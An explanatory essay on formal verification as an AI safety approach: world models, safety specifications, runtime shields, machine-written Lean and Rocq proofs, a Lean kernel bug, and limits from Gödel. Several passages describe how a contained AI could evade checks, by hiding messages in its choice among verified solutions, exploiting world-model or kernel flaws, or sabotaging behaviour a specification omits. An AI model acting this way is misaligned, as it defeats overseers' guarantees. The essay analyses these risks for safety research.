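The main objection to full reverse-engineering is its cost. Researchers have spent years on a single image classifier without explaining all of it. Even if the work grew only in proportion to network size, understanding a language model might cost many times as much as training it, and a developer under competitive pressure would be unlikely to pay for that. The work may well grow faster, because networks don't divide neatly into parts that people can study separately. Some of the information might be impossible to extract in any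 reasonable time. Automating the work with language models would lower the cost, but it would put learned systems back into the trusted base.

Supporters can answer that few people have tried, so nobody knows how hard it is, and that planning may follow cleaner algorithms than image recognition does. But better tools alone won't let an overseer check a network for deception before anyone runs it. The overseer also needs a definition of deception in terms of weights and activations. The usual definitions refer to beliefs and goals, and there is no agreed way to tell from a list of weights what a network believes or wants.

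## The proposal to prove an AI's actions safe against a model of the world

An overseer who cannot define deception in terms of a network's weights can still describe what she doesn't want to happen in the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes checking an AI system's actions against such a description without examining its internal workings. Its 17 authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and Clark Barrett, who helped create Reluplex.

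The proposal has three components. The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. The *safety specification* defines, in that model's terms, which effects are acceptable. The *verifier* has to show that the system meets the specification, provided the world model is right. Ideally it supplies a proof or a sound upper limit on the probability of harm, but the paper also allows estimates that approach such a limit as computing time increases.

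The world model lets the guarantee cover outcomes as well as outputs. The solver proofs about the ACAS Xu networks covered only the advisories, not whether the aircraft would avoid a collision.

Dalrymple and colleagues' proposal doesn't depend on how developers built the AI system or whether anyone can interpret it. If every output has to pass the verifier before it takes effect, confused or hostile representations will only cause the verifier to reject more outputs. The trusted base therefore excludes the system's representations but includes the world model, the specification, the verifier, the sensors, and whatever prevents an unapproved output from taking effect.

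### A robot that must not hit anything

*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) describes robots that suit this kind of proof. A large controller network takes in camera images and an instruction, such as which coloured area to drive to. It passes a short list of numbers, each between −1 and 1, to a small safety module with two layers of 32 units. The module also takes in simple sensor readings and chooses the action. In the indoor task, a laser scanner measures distances of up to 3 metres along 11 rays in front of the robot. The robot can turn left, turn right or go forward, and covers at most 6.3 centimetres in a quarter-second step.

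Corsi and colleagues verify only the small module. They require it to obey its safety rules for every list of numbers the controller could send, so the result holds even if the controller misreads the instruction or hallucinates.

Suppose that one rule forbids going forward when the ray straight ahead reads less than 10 centimetres. This rule concerns the module's output. To prove anything about collisions, we need a world model, which for a round robot might contain these assumptions:

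- The robot advances at most 6.3 centimetres in a step, and turns on the spot.
- The scanner overstates a distance by at most 2 centimetres.
- Obstacles stand still, and the ray straight ahead always hits the nearest one in the robot's path.

The robot goes forward only if the ray reads at least 10 centimetres, so the nearest obstacle is at least 8 centimetres away before the step and at least 1.7 centimetres away after it. If the robot turns, it gets no closer to anything. A robot that starts clear of obstacles is therefore still clear after one step, and by the same argument after any number of steps.

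People move, but the world model can allow for this without predicting where they will go. It can specify a set of possible behaviours, which computer scientists call *nondeterminism*, and the proof must then hold for all of them. If a person may walk in any direction at up to 1.5 metres a second, or 37.5 centimetres in a step, the robot can go forward only if the ray reads at least 45.8 centimetres, the sum of 37.5, 6.3 and 2. But someone could still walk into the robot while it is standing still, so the specification has to change from "no contact" to "no contact during a forward step". The robot would also be unable to move through a crowd.

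This proof would not keep the robot safe at the top of a staircase. A scanner that points horizontally detects nothing there, so the module may go forward and the robot will fall, even though every step of the reasoning was valid. The robot could also hit a glass door that lets the laser through, and it might hit a chair. If the 11 rays are evenly spread over a half-circle, neighbouring rays are 18 degrees apart, which leaves gaps of about 16 centimetres at a distance of half a metre, and a chair leg in the robot's path could stand in one of them. The designer can add assumptions that rule out stairs, glass and thin objects, but only after thinking of them.

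### Allowing for errors in the world model

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest including the chance that the world model is wrong in the guarantee. If it is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and the proof covers n steps, the system will meet the specification with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

The robot takes 115,200 steps in an eight-hour day. If ε is one in a million, the guarantee for the day is 89 per cent. Raising it to 99 per cent requires an ε of about one in 11 million. No proof can supply that number, so someone has to estimate it by watching the robot. Showing that ε is this small would take about 34 million steps in which the model was never wrong, by the rule of 3/n for tests without a failure. That is about 100 days of continuous driving in places like those where the robot will work.

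The formula also treats ε as a fixed rate, which is reasonable for a slipping wheel but less so for a capable planner. A system that searches many plans for the highest-scoring one that the verifier would accept may favour plans that exploit a mistake in the model. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss the same danger for specifications as Goodhart's law. A measure that tracks harm well in ordinary situations may stop tracking it once a system optimises against that measure. A proof about a more capable system therefore needs a more accurate world model.

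### Levels of rigour

The paper grades each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The three scales are separate, so entries in the same row are not equally rigorous.

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, with assumptions left implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Learned black-box simulator | Human judges assess safety | Improvised tests |
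| 2 | Learned source of causal models, tested against human-made ones | Ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | Standard tests |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Handwritten rules for limited properties | Randomised tests built from templates |
| 4 | Models proved consistent with the laws of physics | Logical rules that use neural networks to recognise some concepts | Automated search for failures, using outputs only |
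| 5 | None needed, because the specification covers all possible worlds | AI-assembled rules whose parts people have audited | The same search, also using internal states |
| 6 | – | Handwritten rules for comprehensive properties | Sampling that would eventually cover every input |
| 7 | – | Everything that people might want, in all contexts | The same, aimed first at likely failures |
| 8 | – | – | The same, with known coverage after a finite time |
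| 9 | – | – | Sound limit on the probability of failure |
| 10 | – | – | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

Strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. Dalrymple and colleagues consider level 9 sufficient for a formal proof, because a program of a few hundred lines can check a proof that nobody could read.

Learned representations can return to the trusted base through the world model or the specification. A level 1 world model is itself a network, so an overseer who uses one to avoid trusting the AI must trust that network instead. A level 4 specification might use a network to decide what counts as a person, in which case the guarantee is only as good as that network's classifications. For complicated environments, one approach the paper describes is to have language models write the world model as a program, whose level depends on how thoroughly people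 audit it. The authors expect the main difficulty to be making such programs predict accurately.

Different parts of one system can have models with different levels of rigor. An engineer might have a very rigorous model of a sensor and a much weaker one of the people around it.

### What the robots achieved

The corridor proof above was easy because it assumed that the module follows the rules. Corsi and colleagues had to prove this for a trained network, and they found that it did not hold for every input. Their program divides the module's possible inputs into a certified region, where the module follows the rules, and a remainder. In the remainder, a *runtime shield* checks each action before the robot carries it out and replaces any that would break a rule.

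| Simulated task | Inputs certified | Success without and with shield | Violations without and with shield | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a disc in a square arena | 99.4% | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% | 0.09% |
| Indoor robot, custom controller | 78.9% | 73.1% / 71.3% | 1.3% / 0% | 0.12% |
| Indoor robot, ready-made controller | 91.2% | 80.1% / 68.2% | 2.7% / 0% | 1.13% |
| Outdoor four-legged robot | 82.7% | 89.6% / 87.2% | 1.6% / 0% | 0.74% |

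Certification took between 23 seconds and 55 minutes for each task, and it only has to be done once. The shield lowered the ready-made controller's success rate by 12 percentage points, although Corsi and colleagues describe its effect on performance as small. The robot with that controller had a larger certified region than the other indoor robot, so the size of the region is a poor guide to how much the shield will interfere. Interference depends more on how often the robot enters the remainder and proposes something unsafe there.

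The certificate is also weaker than a proof that the module never breaks a rule. It shows, with 99.99 per cent confidence, that the module breaks a rule on at most 0.5 per cent of the certified region. The robot could spend much of its time in that 0.5 per cent. Corsi and colleagues' bound on the rate of violations is

0.005 × (certified share) × (peak concentration),

where the peak concentration is 1 if the robot visits all possible inputs equally often. A robot that spent its time evenly in one hundredth of them would have a concentration of 100. For the indoor robot with the custom controller, the bound would then allow violations 39 per cent of the time. With 11 distance readings, most combinations will never occur in a real building, so the true concentration is probably far higher and the bound vacuous. The absence of violations in the simulations is better evidence that the shield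 works, but it is evidence from testing.

The team also tested a physical robot, using a version of the module certified on 77.1 per cent of its inputs. The robot had no collisions in 18 runs with the shield, but collided in 27.8 per cent of runs without it. It reached its target 61.1 per cent of the time either way. Eighteen collision-free runs are still compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a collision rate of up to 15 per cent. Corsi and colleagues add that the guarantee depends on properly calibrated sensors and can't cover hazards the sensors don't measure, such as a glass placed too near the edge of a table.

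On the paper's scales, these robots have a level 3 specification and a verifier that comes close to level 9. Their world model is largely implicit, because the team verified rules about actions and relied on engineering judgement about which actions lead to collisions.

### Whether anyone can describe the world well enough

Critics of the proposal argue that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that physics, biology and human behaviour have no complete set of symbolic rules. Engineers proved that the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021 was free of certain internal faults, but the proof did not cover the landing itself or hardware faults such as a defective transistor in the computer. Despite enormous investment in self-driving cars, there is still no proof that they won't crash.

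Proving safety is even harder in biology. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest an AI system that would verify, for any DNA sequence, that the risk of harmful uses stays below a set limit. Critics reply that predicting what a new virus does to a person would mean simulating a whole body for years, whereas a leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes of one unusually simple cell's life. Even a perfect simulator would need to start from detailed measurements of the body, which nobody can make.

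Supporters, some of whom co-wrote the paper, answer that a world model can be right without being precise. It must include everything that could really happen, but it may include much else. This is called *conservative over-approximation*, as in the example of the person walking in the corridor. The robot's designer needs only a speed that people won't exceed, not a theory of why they walk where they do. For a virus, supporters suggest comparing each of its proteins with each protein on the surface of human cells. If no pair could let the virus into a cell, it cannot infect anyone. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies.

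This answer works where engineers know a limit that holds in the real world, as they do for speeds, loads and voltages. For the virus, they would need a reliable limit on how any two proteins might interact, and finding one is a large part of the original problem. The test also doesn't cover a sequence that does harm without infecting cells, such as one that codes for a toxin.

A second defence is to prove something narrower. A safety board could approve a list of DNA sequences, and engineers could prove that a synthesis machine makes nothing else. The proof would cover the software and hardware, and the board would remain responsible for judging the biology. This is sensible, and Dalrymple and colleagues include a similar example, a synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. But their other examples include an AI doctor checked against a model of the human body and an AI that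 designs interventions in the climate. The objection does not rule out the narrow examples, but for now it seems decisive against these broader ones.

Supporters also expect AI to help people write world models, much as it helps them write programs. Critics doubt this help will arrive soon enough, because AI has made faster progress at finding proofs than at working out what to assume.

### Whether the problem has only moved

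In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software testing tool, first argues that even a model with a few billion weights is far too large for verification tools. He adds that proofs which treat its rounded arithmetic as exact are irrelevant. These objections don't apply to this proposal, because the gate is outside the large network. Corsi and colleagues, for example, never had to verify their controllers.

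His stronger objection is that someone who proves an AI safe relative to a world model still has the problem of showing that the model matches reality, so "you've just moved it around a bit". He would rather people spent their time on threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and asking why it would or wouldn't.

Dalrymple and colleagues partly anticipated this. They argue that every safety strategy relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model makes those beliefs explicit, so regulators and the public can challenge them. The corridor example supports their argument. Its assumptions fit in three lines, and a building manager who knows nothing about neural networks could object that the second floor has a glass door, which nobody could do by reading the controller's weights.

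But a written list of assumptions helps people find false assumptions more than missing ones. The staircase was not in the model, so an auditor would have to think of it herself, using threat modelling. Hatfield-Dodds is therefore right that the problem has moved. Moving it helps when the new problem is easier, as it is for a slow robot in a known building, but achieves little when the world model has to describe how millions of people will respond to what they read.

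Supporters, including Dalrymple and colleagues, also recommend monitoring the system in use and switching to a simple backup controller when observations stop matching the model. The guarantee depends on the model being right, and monitoring tests whether it is, so one critic's objection that a real guarantee would make monitoring pointless seems too harsh. The weakness of monitoring is that it can detect only errors that show up in the sensors before the harm occurs. It would detect wheels that slip a little more each day, but the clear readings at the top of the stairs would look normal.

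The backup must also be safe to use. A corridor robot can usually stop, but a car on a motorway or the controller of a power grid can't safely switch off. One design deals with this by proving only that, after the next couple of steps, the backup could still bring the system to safety. The proof then covers seconds instead of months, and the designer needs a trustworthy backup but not a complete analysis of the main controller.

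### Conversation and other open domains

Nondeterminism becomes useless when people can respond in too many ways. A model that allowed for every possible reaction to a chatbot's reply would include someone using the reply to hurt somebody, so the verifier would never approve a reply. Ruling out the harmful reactions would require a theory of human psychology. Supporters accept that the approach doesn't suit chatbots and recommend it for problems like managing electrical grids and supply chains.

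Critics reply that advocates cite closed, well-understood domains to show that the approach can work, but justify its importance by citing powerful general systems that might manipulate people. Supporters answer that they would contain such a system, letting it deliver only solutions that the verifier has checked. The system might still hide a message in its choice among acceptable solutions. If k solutions would pass and the system may also decline to answer, its choice carries up to log₂(k + 1) bits. A proof that only one solution exists reduces this to one bit, but few practical tasks have only one acceptable solution. The corridor robot, choosing among three moves four times a second, could send about six bits a second to anyone watching.

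This part of the critics' case still holds. Containment may make a dangerous system useful for some engineering problems, but most people use language models for work that nobody can specify this way, and developers would keep selling them for it. A proof about a grid controller doesn't protect anyone from a different system that never passes through a gate.

Anyone relying on the proof also needs to know that the machine in front of them is the one the proof covers. Supporters suggest cryptographic signatures and tamper-evident hardware, which would help but would also become part of the trusted base.

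### The Safeguarded AI programme

The largest public attempt to carry out the proposal is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple started at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). According to Ammann's revised programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), the programme set out in 2024 to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. Success was meant to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind verified "gatekeepers".

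ARIA planned to fund tools for writing world models and checking proofs, a team to train specialised AI to use them, and applications. In April 2025 it chose nine teams for the applications. One of them, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025), is SAGEflex, which aims to coordinate millions of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries on Britain's power grid. Each device would make its own decisions with a learned controller. Grid operators have refused to adopt such controllers without guarantees, so the team is writing safety specifications and test problems. A world model for this task has to cover the physics of the network, on which engineers agree, and the habits of the devices' owners. The guarantee would fail if the model assumed that owners act independently and a tariff change led a million of them to charge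 their cars at the same minute.

In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that he stopped the programme's competition to train specialised AI shortly before applications closed, because he expected ordinary frontier models to gain the same abilities anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million to the tools. It also cancelled the second round of applications to physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. Dalrymple became an adviser, and Ammann, another co-author of the 2024 paper, replaced him as director.

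Ammann's political reason for the change, alongside her technical one, is that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely to arrive in time, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient. In her thesis, she also accepts much of what Hatfield-Dodds said. As machines take over proving, she writes, trust concentrates in the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people have to audit carefully. Part of the programme is research on how to help them do so, for example by generating cases that expose a hidden assumption. She also lists as unsolved the problem of showing an outsider that a proof applies to the system in question.

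By the autumn of 2026, the programme had mostly produced groundwork. ARIA's web page for the programme, *Safeguarded AI*, describes an open-source toolkit that teams are still building and testing, and eight new cybersecurity projects that share £22 million. One of the earlier application teams has interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of those chains, and begun working with companies. ARIA does not report any physical system running under the kind of guarantee the 2024 paper described. The programme ends in 2027, so the first proofs at scale will probably concern software.

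The method suits software better than robots because the definition of a programming language already supplies most of the world model. Hatfield-Dodds broadly favours using AI to write verified programs and objects only to treating that as a substitute for making general AI safe. Proofs about software still depend on some physical assumptions. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.

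## Machine-written proofs checked by a small program

The usual tool for formal proofs about software is a *proof assistant*, such as Lean or Rocq, which checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. People used to write most of these proofs by hand, which took years for a large program. Language models now write millions of lines of them. The models make mistakes and might even produce deceptive proofs, but this does no harm as long as the checker is sound and somebody has stated the right theorem.

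### What the kernel does

The part of a proof assistant that gives the verdict is a small program called the *kernel*. Here is a three-line proof in Lean that if p and q are both true, then so are q and p:

```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p :=
  have hq : q := h.right
  And.intro hq h.left
```

The first line states the theorem and gives the name h to the assumption "p and q". Lean treats a proof as an object whose *type* is the statement it proves, so the kernel checks a proof by working out types. The type of h is p ∧ q, so its right half, h.right, proves q, as the second line claims, and its left half, h.left, proves p. And.intro combines a proof of A and a proof of B into a proof of "A and B". Here it produces a proof of q ∧ p, which matches the first line, so the kernel accepts it. If the last line had been "And.intro h.left hq", its type would have been p ∧ q instead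 of q ∧ p, and the kernel would have rejected it.

Lean's kernel, the small program that checks proofs, checks each step regardless of who proposed it or why, so a prover can guess a million times and lose only time. Other parts of Lean fill in details that people leave out, and the kernel checks the result. An error in those parts can't get an invalid proof accepted, though it could change which statement the proof is about.

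### 123 libraries that do not crash

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with Theorem, a formal methods company. Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, all from OSS-Fuzz, a Google fuzzing project. A fuzz test runs a program on enormous numbers of generated inputs and checks for crashes, so it already contains a rough specification that nothing should go wrong whatever the input.

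The team turned these expectations into theorems covering 239 entry points, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). They state that for every input under 64 megabytes, the program exits normally, without a crash, a failed internal check or a memory-safety error (such as writing outside the memory set aside for it). Claude wrote the proofs and Rocq's kernel checked them within a few weeks. The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing could not have replaced the proofs.

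Smith (2026) puts the length of the proofs at 180 million lines in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, while Keles (2026) refers to a billion lines in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*. Even the lower figure is 3,000 times the length of the Rocq proof of the four-colour theorem, a landmark from 2005 that took about 60,000 lines according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026). The length doesn't affect what a user has to trust, because the kernel checks every line.

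The work also uncovered hundreds of bugs, according to *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, from the Ukrainian news agency РБК-Украина. In one library, a counter could fall below its minimum during decompression and cause a write outside the permitted memory. Another bug let a program bypass a limit on loading files, and a third was in libexpat, a popular XML parser. A fault in an image decoder appeared only with an input of about 64 megabytes and more than two gigabytes of memory, conditions that a fuzzer would rarely create. Claude repaired faults and wrote new proofs for the corrected programs.

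The theorems are so modest that a program that ignored its input and exited at once would satisfy them, so a decompressor with such a proof may still return the wrong file. Likewise, if a patch stopped a crash by making a library refuse valid files, the proof would still succeed, and only ordinary tests or a stronger specification would reveal the damage. Anthropic limits the guarantee to the properties, inputs and assumptions in each proof. The proofs assume a program that runs as a single thread with all its library code built in, on a modelled RISC-V processor with a fixed amount of memory and a modelled version of Linux. Anthropic is publishing some of the proofs, the specifications that Claude could not prove and the trusted components, and has invited outsiders to check them.

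Google DeepMind attempted a stronger specification for a single library. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* describes a proof that the compiled encryption code of Signal, a messaging app, meets a specification of the cryptography, which an empty program would not. AI agents wrote 1.2 million lines of Lean about the mathematics of the protocol and 5.3 million to connect it to the program's instructions. They also drafted the specifications with the human team and flagged 1 per cent of the codebase for people to review. Although small, this review is important because the kernel can't detect an error in a definition.

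### Mathematical proofs that nobody has read

A mathematical statement is often short even when its proof is very long. Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Anthropic reports that Claude, working largely on its own, wrote the first complete computer-checked proof in 11 days in August 2026. Anthropic counts 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines of Lean. Kevin Buzzard, who leads a separate effort to formalise the theorem, compiled the code himself. He thinks we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. Mathematicians had accepted a proof since the 1990s, so there was little doubt that the theorem was true.

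In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude's help. The hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, had been open since 1859. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that he published about 17 million lines of Lean instead of a paper. The organisation that develops Lean declared "full confidence" in the proof the day after the announcement.

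ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* describes the checks behind this verdict. All 175,187 modules compiled, and a rebuild on an isolated machine produced an identical proof file of more than 61 billion bytes. Two independently written checkers accepted the whole proof, and the five central theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

The check on axioms is essential because Lean lets anyone add new ones. A prover could add the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom and then "prove" it in one line, and the kernel would accept the proof. Lean can list the axioms a theorem depends on, which would reveal the added axiom. Someone who accepts the standard axioms, which include a version of the axiom of choice, then has to check only that the final statement and its definitions express the Riemann hypothesis. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, called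 the proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" but added that no human understands it yet.

*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, which OpenAI released in October 2026, consists of 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, many of them with Lean proofs. OpenAI warns that the results without formal proofs could contain errors. For those, a reader has to follow the whole argument or trust somebody who has.

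### A false theorem that Lean accepted

The kernel is a program, so it can have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar, an expert in formal verification, published what he first described as an AI-assisted refutation of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Kumar's Lean proof established that some number never reaches 1, without identifying one.

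IT之家's *AI 辅助“推翻”考拉兹猜想失败，Lean 4.32.2 修复内核漏洞* (2026) recounts that Kumar then found that the same method made Lean accept "False", a statement that is never true. Since anything follows from a falsehood, the method could have "proved" any theorem. Another researcher, Kiran Gopinathan, reduced the problem to a short example and reported it on 28 July. When handling certain nested data types, the kernel sometimes skipped a check on parameters that don't appear in the data itself. Lean's developers proposed a fix about an hour after the report and released it the same day.

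This was a failure of soundness, and it is more worrying with machine provers than with human ones. A person writing an honest proof is unlikely to stumble on such a hole, but training that rewards a model whenever the kernel accepts a proof also rewards it for exploiting one. Keles notes that people now discuss new Lean proofs with this possibility in mind.

The main defence is to run several kernels written by different programmers. Hindustan Times argues that a bug in one is unlikely to be present in another. Some caution is warranted, because the 27 separately written programs in the experiment failed together far more often than chance would predict. Still, a false proof would have to exploit a fault in every kernel that checks it, which is much harder than exploiting one. ENTER.CO adds that the two independent checkers in the Riemann case come with formal proofs that they cannot accept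 a false proof. Those proofs have assumptions too, but they address the kind of fault that Kumar found.

### True theorems that miss the point

A perfect kernel can still certify a useless statement. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, give an example from FaithformBench, a test of programs that translate ordinary mathematics into Lean. The input contained a deliberate mistake: "3^x = 5, so 3^(x+2) = 51". The correct value is 45, since adding 2 to the exponent multiplies 5 by 9. One program produced

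```
theorem step (x : ℕ) (h : 3^x = 5) : 3^(x+2) = 51
```

Here x : ℕ means that x is a natural number. The powers of 3 are 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on, so the assumption that 3^x = 5 can never hold. The theorem is therefore true, and the kernel is correct to accept a proof of it. One could also prove from the same assumption that 3^(x+2) is 52. A simple safeguard is to require an example that satisfies the assumptions, which doesn't exist in this case.

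Other errors are harder to catch. In a study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, an AI agent translated graduate-level mathematics into Lean statements. Lean accepted 89.5 per cent of them as well formed, but only 60.5 per cent had the intended meaning. In another study, language models wrote specifications for programs that sometimes allowed wrong outputs or rejected correct ones, and language models judging the specifications missed a quarter of these failures. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in showing that it needs experts. But these figures come from other researchers, and anyone can easily check the theorem about 3^x.

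Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) suggests that checking code depends heavily on knowing the intended rule, since Claude Mythos 5 was much better at finding violations of a rule than at working out the rule. The researchers gave the model the source code of programs with 21 known logic bugs, in which software breaks a rule that its developers may never have written down. In one method, the model attempted an informal proof that the code was correct. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026), this method found 8 of the bugs when the model had to infer the rule and all 21 when the researchers supplied it. Supplying the rule also hints at where to look, so some of the improvement may not come from better reasoning about correctness.

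A proof may also be about the wrong program. When researchers asked Claude for a formal model of the Raft algorithm as implemented in Etcd, a distributed database, it returned essentially the model in the appendix of the original Raft paper. That model passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Tolmach and Klaus report that models written by leading AI systems scored almost 100 per cent for correct syntax and about 46 per cent for agreement with the real code.

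Proving theorems about compiled code, as Anthropic and Google DeepMind did, avoids this problem. The proof is about the instructions the processor will carry out, so nobody has to trust the compiler or an AI's paraphrase of the source code. Keles approves of this but considers the remaining trusted base "still huge", because it includes the formal descriptions of the processor and of how Linux treats a running program. He wants people to stop calling software "formally verified" and to name the properties they have proved instead. This seems right, because even CompCert, a compiler, and seL4, an operating-system kernel, turned out to have bugs, although experts had carefully verified both and others had reviewed the work.

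### The program and its author

These proofs don't certify Claude, just as multiplying 83 by 97 didn't certify the machine that factored 8051. Rocq's kernel would accept the same proofs from a model whose goal was to sabotage the libraries. The many accepted proofs show that Claude is good at proving things, but not that it is reliable when no kernel is checking its work.

A hostile author could also exploit whatever the specification doesn't cover. Suppose a specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order and contain the same items as the input. The author could write a program that sorts correctly but also sends a copy of the list to somebody else, and the proof would still be valid. To rule this out, the specification has to cover everything the program does, including its network traffic.

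Cryptographers can certify the producer's identity. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a system for proving that a particular language model generated a particular reply. This would let an evaluator confirm that customers get the model she tested. An ordinary proof about a model doesn't establish this. In tests with a model of 400 billion weights, checking a proof for a 1,024-token request took about 17 seconds. Generating text this way used about 72 times as much graphics-processor time as usual. The certificate doesn't establish that the reply is true or harmless. Although Lean checked the soundness theorem, the developers don't promise that their paper, the Lean version and the running code all describe the same system.

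### Turning a network into a program

In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, MIT physicist Max Tegmark suggests using powerful networks only to discover algorithms, which the networks would then write out as ordinary programs with proofs. People would run the programs and leave the networks switched off, so the networks themselves would not need to be certified.

An early version of the idea derived programs from the inner workings of small networks. In *Opening the AI Black Box* (2024), Michaud, Tegmark and colleagues trained recurrent networks, which read an input one item at a time and carry activations from each step to the next. Their method, MIPS, converts these activations into a few whole numbers, then searches for a simple formula that reproduces how the numbers change. It turned networks into working Python programs for 32 of 62 algorithmic tasks. GPT-4, asked to write the programs directly,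 solved 30, but MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 did not.

Binary addition shows how extraction could lead to a proof. Suppose a network reads two binary numbers from the right, one pair of digits at a time, and its activations always fall into one of two clusters. Call the clusters c = 0 and c = 1. If a and b are the next digits, the extracted program might be

s = 1 if a + b + c is odd, and 0 otherwise,

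c′ = 1 if a + b + c is at least 2, and 0 otherwise,

where s is the output digit and c′ is the next value of c. The clusters evidently stand for the carry, but the proof doesn't depend on that interpretation. Let A, B and S be the numbers formed by the first n digits of the two inputs and the output. We want to show that, after every step,

A + B = S + c × 2ⁿ.

This holds at the start, when everything is zero. The next digits add (a + b) × 2ⁿ to the left side. The program's two rules ensure that a + b + c = s + 2c′, so the new total is S + s × 2ⁿ + c′ × 2ⁿ⁺¹, which has the same form with one more digit. Once the program writes out the final carry, it is therefore correct for numbers of any length. The proof would have failed if the extraction had gone wrong, so neither the network nor the extraction method is in the trusted base.

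The proof covers only the program, so the network's activations might still leave the two clusters on inputs longer than any tested. *Attention at Absolute Zero* includes proofs about the trained looped blocks themselves. Someone who replaces the network with the program doesn't need a proof about the network.

Tegmark's current proposal relies less on looking inside the learned system. In what he calls *vericoding*, a person writes the specification and an AI writes both the program and the proof. In his group's tests, this succeeded for 27 per cent of tasks in Lean, 44 per cent in Rust and 82 per cent in Dafny, a language designed for verification. When the program already existed and the AI only had to prove it correct, the success rate was 96 per cent, up from 68 per cent a year earlier. The more recent proofs about compiled libraries suggest these figures are already out of date.

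These success rates are for certificates of different strengths. Tegmark says that 300 lines of Python are enough to check a proof, but Dafny passes its proofs to a large automatic solver, which the user then has to trust. Lean, which is built around a small kernel, had the lowest success rate of the three.

Someone still has to write the specification, and this is the larger difficulty. Metz makes the same point in *Cyber Defence* about start-ups that hope to verify ordinary software, and adds that designers can't anticipate everything that will go wrong once people use it. In Tegmark's example, an algorithm for flying a rocket to a space station, engineers can state the goal precisely, although the proof would still depend on a model of the rocket. Nobody can state the goal that precisely for recognising a dog or giving good advice.

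Tegmark accepts that people can turn only "a modest fraction" of what they know into code. He conjectures that this fraction grows with intelligence, so that a very capable network could turn most of what it has learned into code. He gives no evidence for this in the talk, and the fraction could plausibly shrink instead, since a more capable network may have learned more things that have no short description.

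## What the theorems of Gödel and Rice rule out

A proof accepted by Lean's kernel still rests on Lean's axioms, some of which concern infinite collections that nobody can inspect. In the 1920s, the mathematician David Hilbert hoped to justify such axioms with reasoning so elementary that nobody could doubt it. Kurt Gödel's theorems ended that hope in its original form. His theorems and related ones about computer programs also limit what can be certified about AI, but they don't support the conclusion of several recent papers that nobody can certify an advanced system.

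### Hilbert's programme

By the early twentieth century, mathematicians routinely reasoned about infinite sets, but some of this reasoning led to paradoxes, and critics such as L. E. J. Brouwer rejected much of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hilbert's Program* describes Hilbert's two-step answer. The first step was to write all of mathematics in a formal system, in which every proof is a string of symbols that follows from axioms by fixed rules. The second was to prove that no such string ends in a contradiction, such as 0 = 1.

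The second step could use only *finitary* reasoning, which deals with concrete symbols that a person can survey completely, such as the numerals 1, 11 and 111. Hilbert accepted a general claim, such as 1 + n = n + 1, only as a statement about whichever numeral someone writes down. A claim of consistency has the same form, because it means that whichever string someone writes down is not a proof of 0 = 1.

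In Hilbert's program, infinitary mathematics was the powerful system that critics distrusted, and finitary reasoning, which used simpler logical principles, was meant to verify it. In 1928, Hilbert told the International Congress of Mathematicians that his collaborators had proved number theory consistent, and that only one elementary theorem remained to be proved for analysis, the theory behind calculus. John von Neumann later found a counterexample to the method behind this claim.

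### Gödel's second theorem

A theory is a set of axioms together with rules for drawing conclusions from them. For any theory T whose axioms a program can list, there is a sentence of arithmetic, Con(T), which states that no number encodes a proof of 0 = 1 in T. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is this:

If T is consistent, a program can list its axioms, and T includes enough basic arithmetic, then T does not prove Con(T).

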